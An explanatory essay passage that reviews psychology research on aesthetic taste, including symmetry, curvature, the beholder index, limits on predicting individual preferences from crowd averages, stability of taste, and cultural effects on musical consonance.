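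A short law about learning can predict different tastes in different people. A musicologist who knew the fugue's structure before first hearing it would make no progress with it and might find it dull, while the woman in the example is still enjoying it. But to predict her judgments from the law, a program would also need a record of what she had already heard and understood, which could be far longer than the law itself.

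The evidence for these theories is still limited. Starr describes an experiment with chord sequences from pop songs where listeners especially enjoyed an unexpected chord if they had been confident about what was coming. This fits the learning account, since people learn most from a surprise when it corrects a firm expectation. Witek, Matthews and colleagues found in *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* that the two groups respond differently to harmonic complexity, though this difference may have existed before the musicians trained.

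Another prediction is that, if listening trains the listener, repetition should make complex music more likeable and simple music less likeable. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (2017) reports an experiment that contradicted this.

*Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape* (Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with 12 budgerigars (small parrots). The sounds were rapid sequences of ten tones, played in random order, in one pattern repeated throughout, or in a pattern that changed after every four repetitions. Listeners chose what to hear by where they stood or perched. People stayed 5.5 seconds per visit on average with the constant repetition, 6.1 with the random tones and only slightly longer, 6.3, with the changing patterns. The birds also stayed longer with the changing patterns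 than with the other sounds, but they stayed longest with silence. The experiment did not measure how much listeners learned.

Vessel, Frankel and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a Learning Theory of Aesthetic Appeal Using Category Learning*, tried to change what people know and then measure what they like. They trained 24 people to tell paintings by Henri Martin from paintings by Alfred Sisley. On another day, the participants named the right painter for 82% of the paintings they had trained on and 73% of paintings outside the training range. The theory predicts that people most like things that are partly familiar and partly new. Appeal did rise with how unique a painting seemed (a correlation of 0.33) and slightly with how familiar it seemed (0.15).

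That pattern is promising, but the same people gave all the ratings, and someone may call a painting unique because they like it. Half the participants trained on one range of paintings and half on another, so a stronger test would compare how much the two groups liked the same paintings after training. The paper, a short report of ongoing work, doesn't make that comparison.

### Symmetry and curves

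Symmetry and curved outlines are the features psychologists most often say people generally prefer. Curvature has the larger body of evidence. *How Universal Is Preference for Visual Curvature?* (Chuquichambi, Vartanian and colleagues, 2022) pooled 309 results from 61 studies. On average, people rated curved things 0.39 standard deviations higher than angular ones, but the results ranged from 1.91 in favour of angles to 2.40 in favour of curves.

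One explanation is that sharp shapes signal danger, which should matter most when people react quickly. The preference was larger when people saw items for a limited time (0.75) than when they could look as long as they liked (0.32). However, it was close to zero for rooms and building fronts, and among experts in architecture, design and art. An instinct against sharp edges would have to be weak if training or a different kind of object can cancel it.

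The effect of symmetry depends on the object too. Bertamini, Rampone and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry preference in shapes, faces, flowers and landscapes*, made perfectly symmetrical versions of images and had 42 students rate the beauty of either the original or the altered version of each. Symmetry raised the ratings of abstract shapes, and raised those of faces about a third as much. It made no difference to the ratings of flowers and lowered those of landscapes, probably because a mirrored landscape looks artificial. A taste for symmetry in one kind of image did not reliably carry over to another. For example, students who liked it in faces were no more likely to like it in flowers.

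In *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity*, Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly individuals respond to a feature. They had 116 students rate abstract black-and-white patterns from 1 to 7, then estimated a slope for each student and feature. A slope of 2 for symmetry means the student rates symmetrical patterns two points higher than asymmetrical ones. A negative slope means the student prefers patterns with less of the feature. For complexity and balance, the slope is the change in rating from the lowest level to the highest.

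| Feature | Average slope | Middle half of students | Full range | Share of explained variance due to differences between students' slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved contours | 1.11 | 0.36 to 1.81 | −1.41 to 4.48 | 57% |
| Symmetry | 1.88 | 1.18 to 2.60 | −1.36 to 4.07 | 12% |
| Complexity | 2.13 | 1.18 to 2.97 | −1.66 to 6.62 | 32% |
| Balance | 0.69 | −0.52 to 1.98 | −3.43 to 5.11 | 79% |

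Symmetry comes closest to a general law, since most students liked it and differed mainly in how much. Balance is hardly a law, because more than a quarter of the students preferred unbalanced patterns. Most students also preferred more complex patterns. Corradi and colleagues fitted only straight lines, so they could not have detected the peak in liking that Berlyne predicted at intermediate complexity.

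The slopes for different features were only weakly correlated, with no correlation above 0.24. A learner therefore can't infer someone's taste for balance from their taste for curves and needs a separate slope for each. Openness to experience and intelligence didn't predict the slopes, and knowledge of art and interest in art predicted them only inconsistently.

### Predicting a single judgment

We can compare these laws by how often each would pick the better-liked item in a pair. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations means that a random rating of a curved item is higher than a random rating of an angular one about 61% of the time. With Tang's correlation of −0.16, the image that takes less energy to process has the higher average rating about 55% of the time. In De Bartolo's experiment, the figure for the golden ratio was 53%.

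People tend to prefer curves, ease of processing, and symmetry in shapes and faces, but these tendencies poorly predict whether one person will like a particular object. The inverted U describes many group averages and perhaps half of individuals. The learning theories might predict single judgments better, but nobody can yet measure a person's knowledge well enough to test this.

Adding a person's own slopes should help more than adding another general law, if the learner can estimate them. Corradi and colleagues repeated their experiment with 91 new students and about a third as many patterns, then retested the students 14 days later. Twenty-two ratings per student were too few to estimate even the slope for balance reliably. A student's slope had to change by 3.87 points before the researchers could tell the change from measurement error, and the average slope was only 0.70.

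## How much of taste is shared, and how steady is it?

A general law of liking can predict one person's judgments only as far as people agree. To measure agreement, experimenters have several people rate the same items twice. They then split the variation in the ratings into shared taste, private taste and noise.

Suppose Anna and Beth each rate three photographs from 1 to 7:

| | Lake | Barn | Street | Average |
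|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Beth | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The photographs' average ratings run from 6 down to 2, and these differences are shared taste. Anna's average is two points higher than Beth's, which is a difference in generosity. If they differed in nothing else, Anna's ratings would be 7, 5 and 3. Instead, she gave the lake a point less and the barn a point more. That may be private taste, or she may have rated carelessly. A second round of ratings helps to tell these apart, because only private taste should show up again.

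### The beholder index

In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this split to measure how far beauty is in the eye of the beholder. His beholder index comes in two versions, in which each term is a variance:

b₁ = private / (private + shared)

b₂ = (private + generosity) / (private + generosity + shared)

The first version treats generosity as a habit of using the scale, while the second counts it as taste, since Anna may really enjoy photographs more than Beth does. Both leave out noise, so they give private taste as a share of only the repeatable variation. Generosity doesn't affect paired choices, so the first version is the relevant one for predicting them.

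Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. The women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, then rated them all again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and the variation in their ratings split like this:

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
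|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Generosity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Changes between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| **Index without generosity (b₁)** | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| **Index with generosity (b₂)** | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The paper's headline figures for private taste, 75% for art and 40% for faces, are round numbers that fall between the results from the two versions of the index. Hönekopp had found 0.37 and 0.53 on these versions for women judging men's faces, so at least the first version produced almost the same result in both studies. No good significance test exists for the difference between two beholder indices, and Leder and colleagues didn't attempt one, but the gap between art and faces is wide on either version.

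The split also depends on which items the experimenter picks. If all 100 faces were about equally attractive, the women would have little to agree on, and most of the repeatable variation would look private. Hönekopp warned about this, so Leder and colleagues used pilot ratings to choose artworks and faces that ranged from disliked to liked. Private taste still outweighed shared taste in the ratings of the art.

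The other women rated the items as they thought people in general would. For faces, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who followed their own taste, so they knew very well which faces others found attractive. For the artworks the correlation was only 0.64. They also expected other people to give higher ratings than the first group did, by about 0.7 points for the art and about 0.8 points for the faces.

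### Reliable averages, disagreeing people

Research on taste often reports a statistic that makes agreement look much stronger than it is. In Leder's study, Cronbach's alpha for the artworks was 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. Yet two women's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2 on average. Hönekopp pointed out that alpha grows with the number of raters, so even modest agreement can produce a high value. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the average of n people's ratings has a reliability of

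nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, this gives an alpha of 0.71 for 10 raters, 0.92 for 47 raters (about half of Leder's sample) and 0.996 for 1,000. Individuals agree with each other no better in the group of 1,000 than in the group of 10. A high alpha means that a second group of similar women would produce nearly the same averages, but it is weak evidence that those averages fit any one woman's ratings.

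### How well can the crowd predict one person?

Imagine a program that knows the crowd's average rating of every item exactly, but knows nothing about the person whose ratings it has to predict. That person's steady liking for an item is the crowd's average plus a private departure from it. If private departures make up a share b of the variance in steady liking, then the crowd's average explains the remaining 1 − b. For a typical person, the correlation between the program's predictions and steady taste is the square root of that:

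√(1 − b)

The person's actual ratings also contain noise. If two rounds of ratings by the same person correlate at R, then the program's correlation with one round is

√(1 − b) × √R

For abstract art, with b = 0.75, the first formula gives 0.50. Hönekopp found that people's ratings of faces correlated at 0.74 with their own ratings a week later. Using that value for R, the ceiling for one round of abstract art ratings is 0.43. For faces, with b = 0.40, the first formula gives 0.77 and the ceiling for one round is 0.67.

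Strictly, b should be b₁, the index without generosity, because a correlation within one person ignores how high that person's ratings are overall. The exact b₁ values and retest correlations from Leder's study (retest 0.71 for art and 0.80 for faces) give ceilings of 0.43 for art and 0.71 for faces. So the rounding makes no difference for art and makes the ceiling for faces slightly too low.

A correlation of 0.43 accounts for 18% of the variance in a person's ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the program would correctly pick which of two abstract artworks a person rates higher about 64% of the time, and at the 0.67 ceiling for faces it would be right about 73% of the time. More data on the crowd cannot raise these figures. The same limit applies to a reward model that gives each output one score for everybody.

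A program that also predicted the person's private taste perfectly would reach a correlation of √0.74, or 0.86. Personal information could therefore double the correlation for abstract art but add only about 0.19 for faces. The gains from Higashi's personalized predictions fit this pattern but were much smaller.

### Faces, landscapes, art and voices

Researchers can also measure the ceiling directly by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) did this for several kinds of image in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the results from the published data and found average correlations of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, 0.40 for building interiors,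 0.38 for building exteriors and 0.31 for artworks.

Vessel and colleagues found that people were about equally consistent with themselves for every kind of image, so the low agreement on art did not come from careless rating. The low agreement also appeared in a second task that did not use rating scales, in which people pressed keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen. They again agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about buildings and art.

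A correlation of 0.31 with the group's average implies that two random people's tastes correlate at roughly 0.1, so they agree weakly. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), a press release about the study, says that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite, but that would require opposite tastes.

Vessel's explanation is that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because judging them affects everyday decisions. Buildings and artworks have no such clear relevance for most people, so people have less reason to agree about them.

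Bruder and colleagues tested this idea on voices. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words as if to an adult and as if to an infant. They expected the most agreement about lullabies, which people sing all over the world, and the least about opera. But when 62 people in Germany rated the recordings, the average correlation with other listeners' ratings was 0.51 for lullabies, 0.49 for opera and 0.40 for pop. They expected no difference between the two kinds of speech, but agreement was higher for speech to infants (0.54) than for speech to adults (0.36). So the contrast between natural and artificial things, which describes the results for images well, did not correctly predict agreement about voices.

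How beautiful listeners found a woman's voice depended partly on how she was using it. A singer's average rating for speaking to an adult was unrelated to her average rating for speaking to an infant (a correlation of −0.07). Her ratings in the three singing styles correlated more strongly, at 0.57 to 0.71.

Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed ratings from two large samples of Australian twins. In the main sample, differences between individuals accounted for 69% of all variation in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The total variation includes noise, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Leder's index. Ratings of abstract images were again the most personal, but people agreed more about scenes than about faces, the reverse of Vessel's order. The order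 of those two probably depends on which faces and scenes the experimenters use.

Even identical twins differed in their tastes. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated pairs of the same sex and similar age. Genes and family background therefore make tastes slightly more alike, but most of the agreement between twins also exists between unrelated people.

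How much of taste is shared depends on what people are judging. In Leder's data, private taste contributed three times as much variance as shared taste for abstract art, but for faces shared taste contributed 1.7 times as much as private taste. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, give three to one as a general estimate, citing earlier studies including Leder's and Vessel's, but that ratio doesn't fit the results for faces. Nearly everyone in these studies lived in Europe, North America or Australia, so the figures may overstate agreement between cultures.

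### Typical and untypical taste

The ceilings above are averages, and the group's ratings predict some people's ratings much better than others'. In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) had 200 people, in two groups of 100, rate 88 photographs of ordinary scenes and objects and 88 everyday sounds, such as typing and boiling water. They scored each person by the correlation between that person's ratings and the average of everyone else's.

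In the first group, typicality for images averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.84. The crowd's average therefore explained about 70% of the variance in the most typical person's ratings and about 10% in the least typical person's. No score was negative, so nobody's taste ran opposite to the crowd's. People with typical taste in images also tended to have typical taste in sounds, with correlations of 0.24 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. Correcting for the imprecision of the scores raises these correlations to 0.37 and 0.52.

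Chen and colleagues conclude that people's tastes differ mainly in their typicality. They base this on a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation. The first pattern explained 46% of the variance for images and about 35% for sounds, while no other pattern explained more than 7.5%. People's scores on the first pattern correlated almost perfectly with their typicality.

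That conclusion is too strong, because the analysis treated each rater as a separate measurement of the same images. The largest pattern in such data is the taste that raters share, so a rater who follows it closely is typical almost by definition. The 46% measures how much people agree. The other 54%, which includes both private taste and noise, did not reduce to a second simple pattern.

Typicality is still useful because a learner could estimate it from a few ratings and then know how far to trust the crowd's average for that person. But it doesn't reveal what an untypical person likes instead. Two people with a score of 0.35 may have very different tastes, even though the crowd's average is a poor guide to both.

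Bignardi and colleagues looked for the main dimensions along which the twins differed. The first was generosity, and typicality was only loosely related to the second (correlations of 0.66 to 0.72). Chen's main analysis could not have found generosity because it first put everyone's ratings on a common scale. Bignardi and colleagues estimated that genetic differences explained 26% to 41% of the variation between people in generosity and typicality, except for typicality with abstract images, where they found only environmental influences.

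### Does taste last?

A private preference is worth learning only if the person still has it later. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, found few earlier studies that had checked. Their review and the studies above give these correlations between a person's first and second judgments:

| Time between judgments | Items | Correlation | Source |
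|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Everyday photographs | 0.86 | Chen and colleagues |
| Minutes | Everyday sounds | 0.76 to 0.79 | Chen and colleagues |
| One week | Faces | 0.74 | Hönekopp |
| One week | Faces | 0.80 | Leder and colleagues |
| One week | Abstract art | 0.71 | Leder and colleagues |
| About five months | Geometric shapes | 0.6 to 0.7 | McManus and colleagues |

The figures fall as the interval grows, but they come from different items and different people, so they give only a rough idea of how fast taste drifts. The five-month figure comes from only nine adults. McManus also retested four adults on rectangles after about two years and found fairly strong consistency, although the two tests differed slightly.

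Chen's figures are on the high side because the study replaced people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. It replaced 56 of the first 100 people for various reasons, and 44 of those 56 had rated sounds inconsistently. A developer who collects judgments from the public would encounter many inconsistent raters.

Pugach and colleagues had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank four sets of eight pictures (painted landscapes, painted portraits, and photographs of the same places and people), then rank them again two weeks later. Random ranking would move each picture by 2.6 places on average. Undergraduates were the steadiest group, with an average move of 1.1 places. The average was 1.2 for adults over 30, 1.7 for the oldest group (average age 74), and 2.1 for children aged 3 to 6.

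Pugach and colleagues call this stability rather low, but rankings can understate how stable taste is. Someone who likes three of the eight pictures about equally may reorder them every time without any change in taste, much as Fechner's participants often switched to a neighbouring rectangle. The age pattern is also tentative, because the groups had only 9 to 16 people each and the oldest group lived in Vienna while the others lived in New York State.

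Conversely, people may look steadier than they are because they remember their first answer. Pombo and colleagues tested this by showing 50 people 75 varied photographs, each with a name such as Liv or Fred. People rated every photograph for beauty twice on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated each one from memory, seeing only its name.

The first ratings predicted 81% of the variance in the second ratings when people could see the photographs again, but only 2% when they had just the names. The change between the two ordinary ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points, which Pombo and colleagues estimated would have been 1.00 without memory. Using that estimate, a single rating is typically off by about 0.7 points if both ratings are equally noisy. Memory mattered far more when people rated a single photograph repeatedly, so a retest needs a reasonably large set of items.

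Noise also depends on what else a person is judging. When Pombo and colleagues used 75 photographs of sunsets, the standard deviation of the change rose to 1.31 points. Each rating also drifted towards the one before it, by about 0.12 points for every point on the scale. The drift was 0.18 with 75 pictures of the same fashion model in the same outfit, and there was no detectable drift with varied photographs. A person's taste thus looks steadier when the images vary widely than when they are similar. Preference data are usually closer to the second case, because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt.

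### Two camps behind one average

The shares in Leder's table are averages over 100 items, and some items divide people much more than others. To show how much, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, asked 109 people for pictures whose beauty people would dispute or agree on. This produced two collections, 362 images in all, and 25 new people rated each collection from 1 to 7. The researchers then chose four images from each collection, all with average ratings between about 3.5 and 4.

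Beauty ratings varied more for four disputed images (a bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef) than for four undisputed ones (a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house). The standard deviation was at least 2 points for each disputed image and between 1.3 and 1.6 for each undisputed one. Ratings of the undisputed images clustered around the middle of the scale, while ratings of the disputed images clustered towards both ends. A curve with two peaks fitted the ratings better than a curve with one for three of the disputed images, and the two fitted equally well for the coral reef.

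The tacos averaged 3.9 and the bookshop 3.8. A program that predicts the average would treat them as almost equally beautiful, which is roughly how most people saw the bookshop but not the tacos. Some of the contrast comes from picking extreme cases out of a large collection with few raters. In a new sample of about 50 people, ratings of the disputed images still varied more, but their standard deviation was only about 1.2 times that of the undisputed images, compared with 1.5 times in the first sample.

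The new participants also estimated the average and the standard deviation of their own ratings for each quartet. Their estimates of the average correlated well with the actual values (0.74 and 0.64), but their estimates of the standard deviation were almost unrelated to the actual values (0.18 and 0.09, neither statistically significant). Part of the problem was that few participants understood the statistic, since only 10% could pick out a correct statement about standard deviation and variance. But the same people did somewhat better at estimating the standard deviation of plain lists of numbers, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.41. So people can report roughly how much they like a group of pictures, but measuring how much their reactions vary still requires collecting the individual ratings.

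## How much does taste change with culture and time?

People could share tastes because they have the same human senses or because they have had similar experiences. Psychologists have worked hardest to separate these two explanations in studies of musical consonance, the pleasant effect of certain notes sounding together.

The traditional rule, which is very short, is that notes sound good together when their frequencies form a simple ratio. Musicians call the distance between two notes an interval and measure it in semitones. A semitone is the step from one piano key to the next. Notes an octave apart (12 semitones) have frequencies in the ratio 2:1, and notes a fifth apart (7 semitones) have the ratio 3:2. Western listeners like both, but they tend to dislike the tritone (6 semitones) and the minor second (1 semitone), which have no such simple ratio.

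Two properties of the sound, harmonicity and roughness, might explain this. A sung or plucked note contains many frequencies, called harmonics, that are multiples of the lowest one. When the frequencies of two notes form a simple ratio, their harmonics nearly fit into a single series, so the pair resembles one note, and this property is called harmonicity. Roughness is a rapid flutter in loudness that occurs when two frequencies are close but not equal.

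### Listeners who grew up without harmony

The Tsimane' farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and their traditional music has no harmony or group performance. In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016) played chords over headphones to 64 Tsimane' in a village with no electricity that could be reached only by canoe. For comparison, they tested 26 people in a Bolivian town, 24 in La Paz, and 48 in the United States, of whom 23 were musicians. Everyone rated the pleasantness of each sound on a four-point scale.

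The US listeners strongly preferred consonant chords, musicians most of all. The Bolivians in the town and the city also preferred them, but less strongly, and the Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant.

The Tsimane' had understood the task, since they preferred laughs to gasps and smooth tones to rough ones, as the other groups did. A second study, with 50 Tsimane' and 47 US musicians, used harmonies built from Tsimane' songs. The US musicians preferred the consonant versions even though the songs were foreign to them, and the Tsimane' again had no preference. Most Tsimane' could hear when harmonics were out of tune, but even those who were best at this were indifferent to dissonance.

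Tsimane' ratings of two-note chords followed a simple pattern, but a different one from US ratings. The Tsimane' preferred wider intervals, with a correlation of 0.94 between width and average rating for synthetic notes, compared with 0.07 for US listeners.

McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, repeated the comparison with 28 non-musicians in Boston and 31 Tsimane'. They also asked whether each pair of notes sounded like one sound or two. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations:

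| Effect | Boston | Tsimane' |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring laughs to gasps | 2.56 | 1.07 |
| Preferring smooth tones to rough ones | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Preferring consonant pairs, synthetic notes | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| Preferring consonant pairs, sung notes | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Hearing consonant pairs as one sound more often, synthetic notes | 1.41 | 0.69 |
| Hearing consonant pairs as one sound more often, sung notes | 0.20 | 0.47 |

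Both the Tsimane' and the Boston group heard consonant pairs as more unified, but only the Boston group liked them more. The Tsimane' may still have a weak preference, because a sample of 31 can't rule out an effect of up to about 0.45 for synthetic notes, though it does rule out one as strong as the Boston group's.

Hearing two notes as one doesn't explain individual taste for consonance in the West either. Among 100 Western non-musicians tested online, the tendency to hear consonant pairs as one note didn't predict a preference for them (a correlation of 0.01).

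If exposure creates the preference for consonance, it should appear in Tsimane' who have more contact with the outside world. McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues tested this with 107 villagers in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians* (2025). They scored each person on 16 questions about topics such as schooling, phones, trips to town and Christian hymns, then split the villagers at the median score. The half with more outside contact had a small preference for consonance, and the other half had none. The preference was progressively stronger in residents of a small Bolivian town, a large Bolivian city and Boston.

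This is better evidence than a comparison of distant peoples, but the questions measured general contact with global culture, not hours spent listening to harmony. The more integrated villagers may also have differed in other ways. They probably weren't just better at taking tests, because the groups didn't differ in the other preferences that the same task measured.

### What the ear contributes

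The best evidence that musical taste has perceptual roots comes from experiments that vary the sounds rather than the listeners. In *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms*, Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues (2024) collected 235,440 judgments from people in the United States and South Korea. They drew intervals at random from a continuous range, so most could not be played on a piano. With ordinary tones, 198 US listeners gave their highest ratings to intervals close to those of the Western scale, and rated consonant intervals 0.38 standard deviations above dissonant ones.

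The researchers then built artificial tones with their harmonics spread slightly too far apart. Listeners preferred an octave of 12.78 semitones to the usual 12. That interval lines up the stretched harmonics, which reduces roughness, and listeners could hardly have learned to like it from music. Stretching the harmonics had the same effect on 68 South Korean listeners.

Another experiment imitated the bonang, a set of small gongs from Java whose frequencies don't form a harmonic series. When 170 people heard it with an ordinary tone, their ratings peaked where the two were 2.6, 4.8 and 12.0 semitones apart. The Javanese slendro scale has notes at roughly 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12. The listeners probably had little or no experience of Javanese music, yet their preferences were close to three of the scale's five steps. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that the scale developed partly because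 of how the instruments sound.

Even Western listeners do not always prefer exact simple ratios. They liked octaves and major sixths slightly more when the intervals were a little out of tune, apparently because they enjoyed the slow beating. A formula that combines a liking for harmonicity, a dislike of fast beats and a liking for slow ones fits most of the results. The formula is compact, but listeners would be unlikely to put it into words.

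Marjieh and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their listeners had some exposure to Western music, and that the Tsimane' seem indifferent to harmonicity. Their experiments show that a tone's structure affects which intervals people like, but they don't show that people everywhere would like the same ones.

Dislike of roughness is more likely to be universal. Milne, Smit and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a universal association of auditory roughness with musical stability*, tested 170 people in remote villages in Papua New Guinea and 79 in Sydney. Participants heard two chords in both orders and chose the order that sounded finished. Every group tended to hear rougher chords as less finished, including villagers with almost no experience of harmony. Harmonicity affected only the Sydney musicians' choices. But participants were judging stability, and people may enjoy a chord that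 sounds unfinished.

Some musical traditions cultivate roughness. Women who sing Lithuanian *Sutartinės* value the clash between notes just under two semitones apart and compare it to the sound of bells. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* (Armitage, Lahdelma and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people heard either that interval or a fifth just before classifying a word as positive or negative. Participants were slightly faster when the rough interval came before a negative word or the fifth before a positive one, and the 24 *Sutartinės* singers did not differ from the other three groups in this respect.

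When asked directly, the singers rated the rough interval 3.54 out of 7, the highest average of any group. Armitage and colleagues conclude that culture changes the conscious judgment but not the automatic reaction. The ratings support this only weakly, because Western non-musicians rated the interval almost as high, at 3.36. The singers also gave the fifth the highest rating, 5.67, so their two ratings differed by 2.13 points, more than the Western non-musicians' 1.83.

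Armitage and colleagues also object that the 2016 study left out highly dissonant chords, and that the Tsimane' did dislike seconds when both notes reached the same ear. McDermott and colleagues had reported that dislike themselves and attributed it to roughness, which they treat as separate from dissonance. So the dispute is partly about whether dissonance includes roughness. If it does, some of the aversion to it is probably universal. The liking for chords such as the major triad looks learned. According to Armitage and colleagues, an earlier study in northwest Pakistan found that local and Western listeners both disliked a very rough cluster of notes, but only the Western listeners preferred the major triad.

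### What recurs across countries

*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (Lee, Van Geert and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries. Participants rated rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, and pairs of notes played together or in sequence.

Squares were the most popular rectangles overall, and no country's preferences peaked at the golden ratio. In the 1870s, few of Fechner's participants chose the square, but much of this difference may be due to the range of shapes shown rather than a change in taste. People tend to avoid the ends of a range, and the square was at one end of Fechner's. Lee and colleagues showed both tall and wide rectangles, which put the square in the middle. South Koreans also liked ratios of 4:3 and 3:2, which are common in screens and photographs.

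People generally liked S-shaped lines with two matching bends, and lines with both bends on the same side. Lee and colleagues describe the results for rectangles and lines as a consistent preference for symmetry. But straight lines were among the favourites in Japan and the least liked lines in France. Bluish colours were popular and dark sandy ones unpopular, but the combinations people liked differed by country.

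When notes were played together, listeners in most countries favoured the fifth and the octave. Mexican listeners did not particularly dislike the tritone, and ratings in India and Nigeria varied little between intervals. Ratings differed most between countries for melodies. Some of that difference may be noise, since *Musical consonance* (2025), a review, points out that interval ratings in this study were unreliable even within countries, despite 300 to 500 participants in each.

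In 2018 Gómez-Puerto and colleagues found that people in Mexico, Ghana and Spain all tended to choose curved objects over angular ones. This makes it less likely that the preference for curves is peculiar to Western design, although the Japanese liking for straight lines shows that it doesn't extend to every kind of shape.

People agree most about faces. In 2000 Judith Langlois and colleagues pooled earlier studies and estimated the reliability of average attractiveness ratings at 0.90 within cultures and 0.94 across them. Like Cronbach's alpha, these figures describe averages, so individual tastes can still differ a good deal. In 2007 Little, Apicella and Marlowe compared British people with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and found that both groups preferred symmetrical faces, the Hadza more strongly.

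Other facial preferences vary more across cultures. In 2014 Scott and colleagues tested 962 people in 12 populations and found a preference for very masculine men's faces and very feminine women's faces mostly in highly developed societies. A learner trained on students' ratings could mistake this preference for a universal one.

### Why agreement between countries is weak evidence

Agreement across ten countries is weaker evidence that taste is biological if people in all of them watch the same films and hear the same songs. Lee and colleagues recruited through an online platform, so every participant had access to the internet. The same ambiguity arises in *Consonance Shapes the Multisensory and Emotional Mappings of Musical Intervals*, where 146 English speakers and 64 Mandarin speakers in China agreed that consonant intervals are sweet, smooth and warm. They may have agreed because of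 something about hearing, or because Western harmony is familiar in both places.

A study of rhythm shows that the choice of participants can hide cultural variation. Jacoby (2018), in *Universality and cross-cultural variation in mental representations of music*, describes tests of 39 groups in 15 countries, including indigenous peoples, city dwellers and online participants. People tapped back a random rhythm, then heard their own version and copied that, so the rhythm drifted towards patterns they found natural. The groups varied widely, but testing only students and online participants would have missed much of this variation. With students alone, Jacoby says in PsyPost's *cross cultural research reveals universal bias towards simple rhythmic ratios in music*, "you vastly underestimate the diversity". The experiment measured which rhythms people expect, not which they like, but a survey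 of liking that relies on students and online participants has the same weakness.

Disagreement between groups is more informative than agreement, because one isolated group without a preference refutes the claim that everyone has it, while ten connected countries that share the preference can't establish that claim. Researchers are running out of isolated groups to test. One of the Tsimane' villages in the studies above got solar panels and mobile phone service between 2019 and 2021.

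### Songs, paintings and cars

Popularity can diverge even among people from the same culture. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

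The same song could be much more popular in one world than in another. Songs that did best among the visitors who chose independently rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Watts later cited a song that ranked 26th among the independent visitors, first in one world and 40th in another. Seeing the download counts also made the hits more popular.

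People could only download songs they had chosen to hear, so download counts reflected those choices as well as taste. In 2012 Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a song's popularity mainly affected whether people tried it, and had little effect on whether they downloaded it after listening. The experiment therefore shows that sales charts and download counts can mislead a learner about taste, but it is weaker evidence that the crowd changed how the songs sounded to people.

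Repeated exposure seems to change how much people like paintings. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting found that students tended to prefer the Impressionist paintings that appeared more often in books. After he repeatedly showed the rarer paintings during a lecture course, students no longer favoured the common ones. But when Meskin and colleagues repeatedly showed students works by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whom critics generally despise, in a 2013 study, the students came to like them less. Repetition may give people time to notice faults as well as merits.

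Carbon and Hesslinger (2014), in *Stable aesthetic standards delusion*, tried to shift judgments of the *Mona Lisa*. Thirty-one people, mostly students, spent ten minutes answering questions about either the original in the Louvre or a brighter copy in the Prado. They then rated 49 computer-made blends of the two. Each group gave higher ratings for artistic quality to blends closer to the version it had studied. The difference between the groups persisted after everyone had compared the two paintings side by side.

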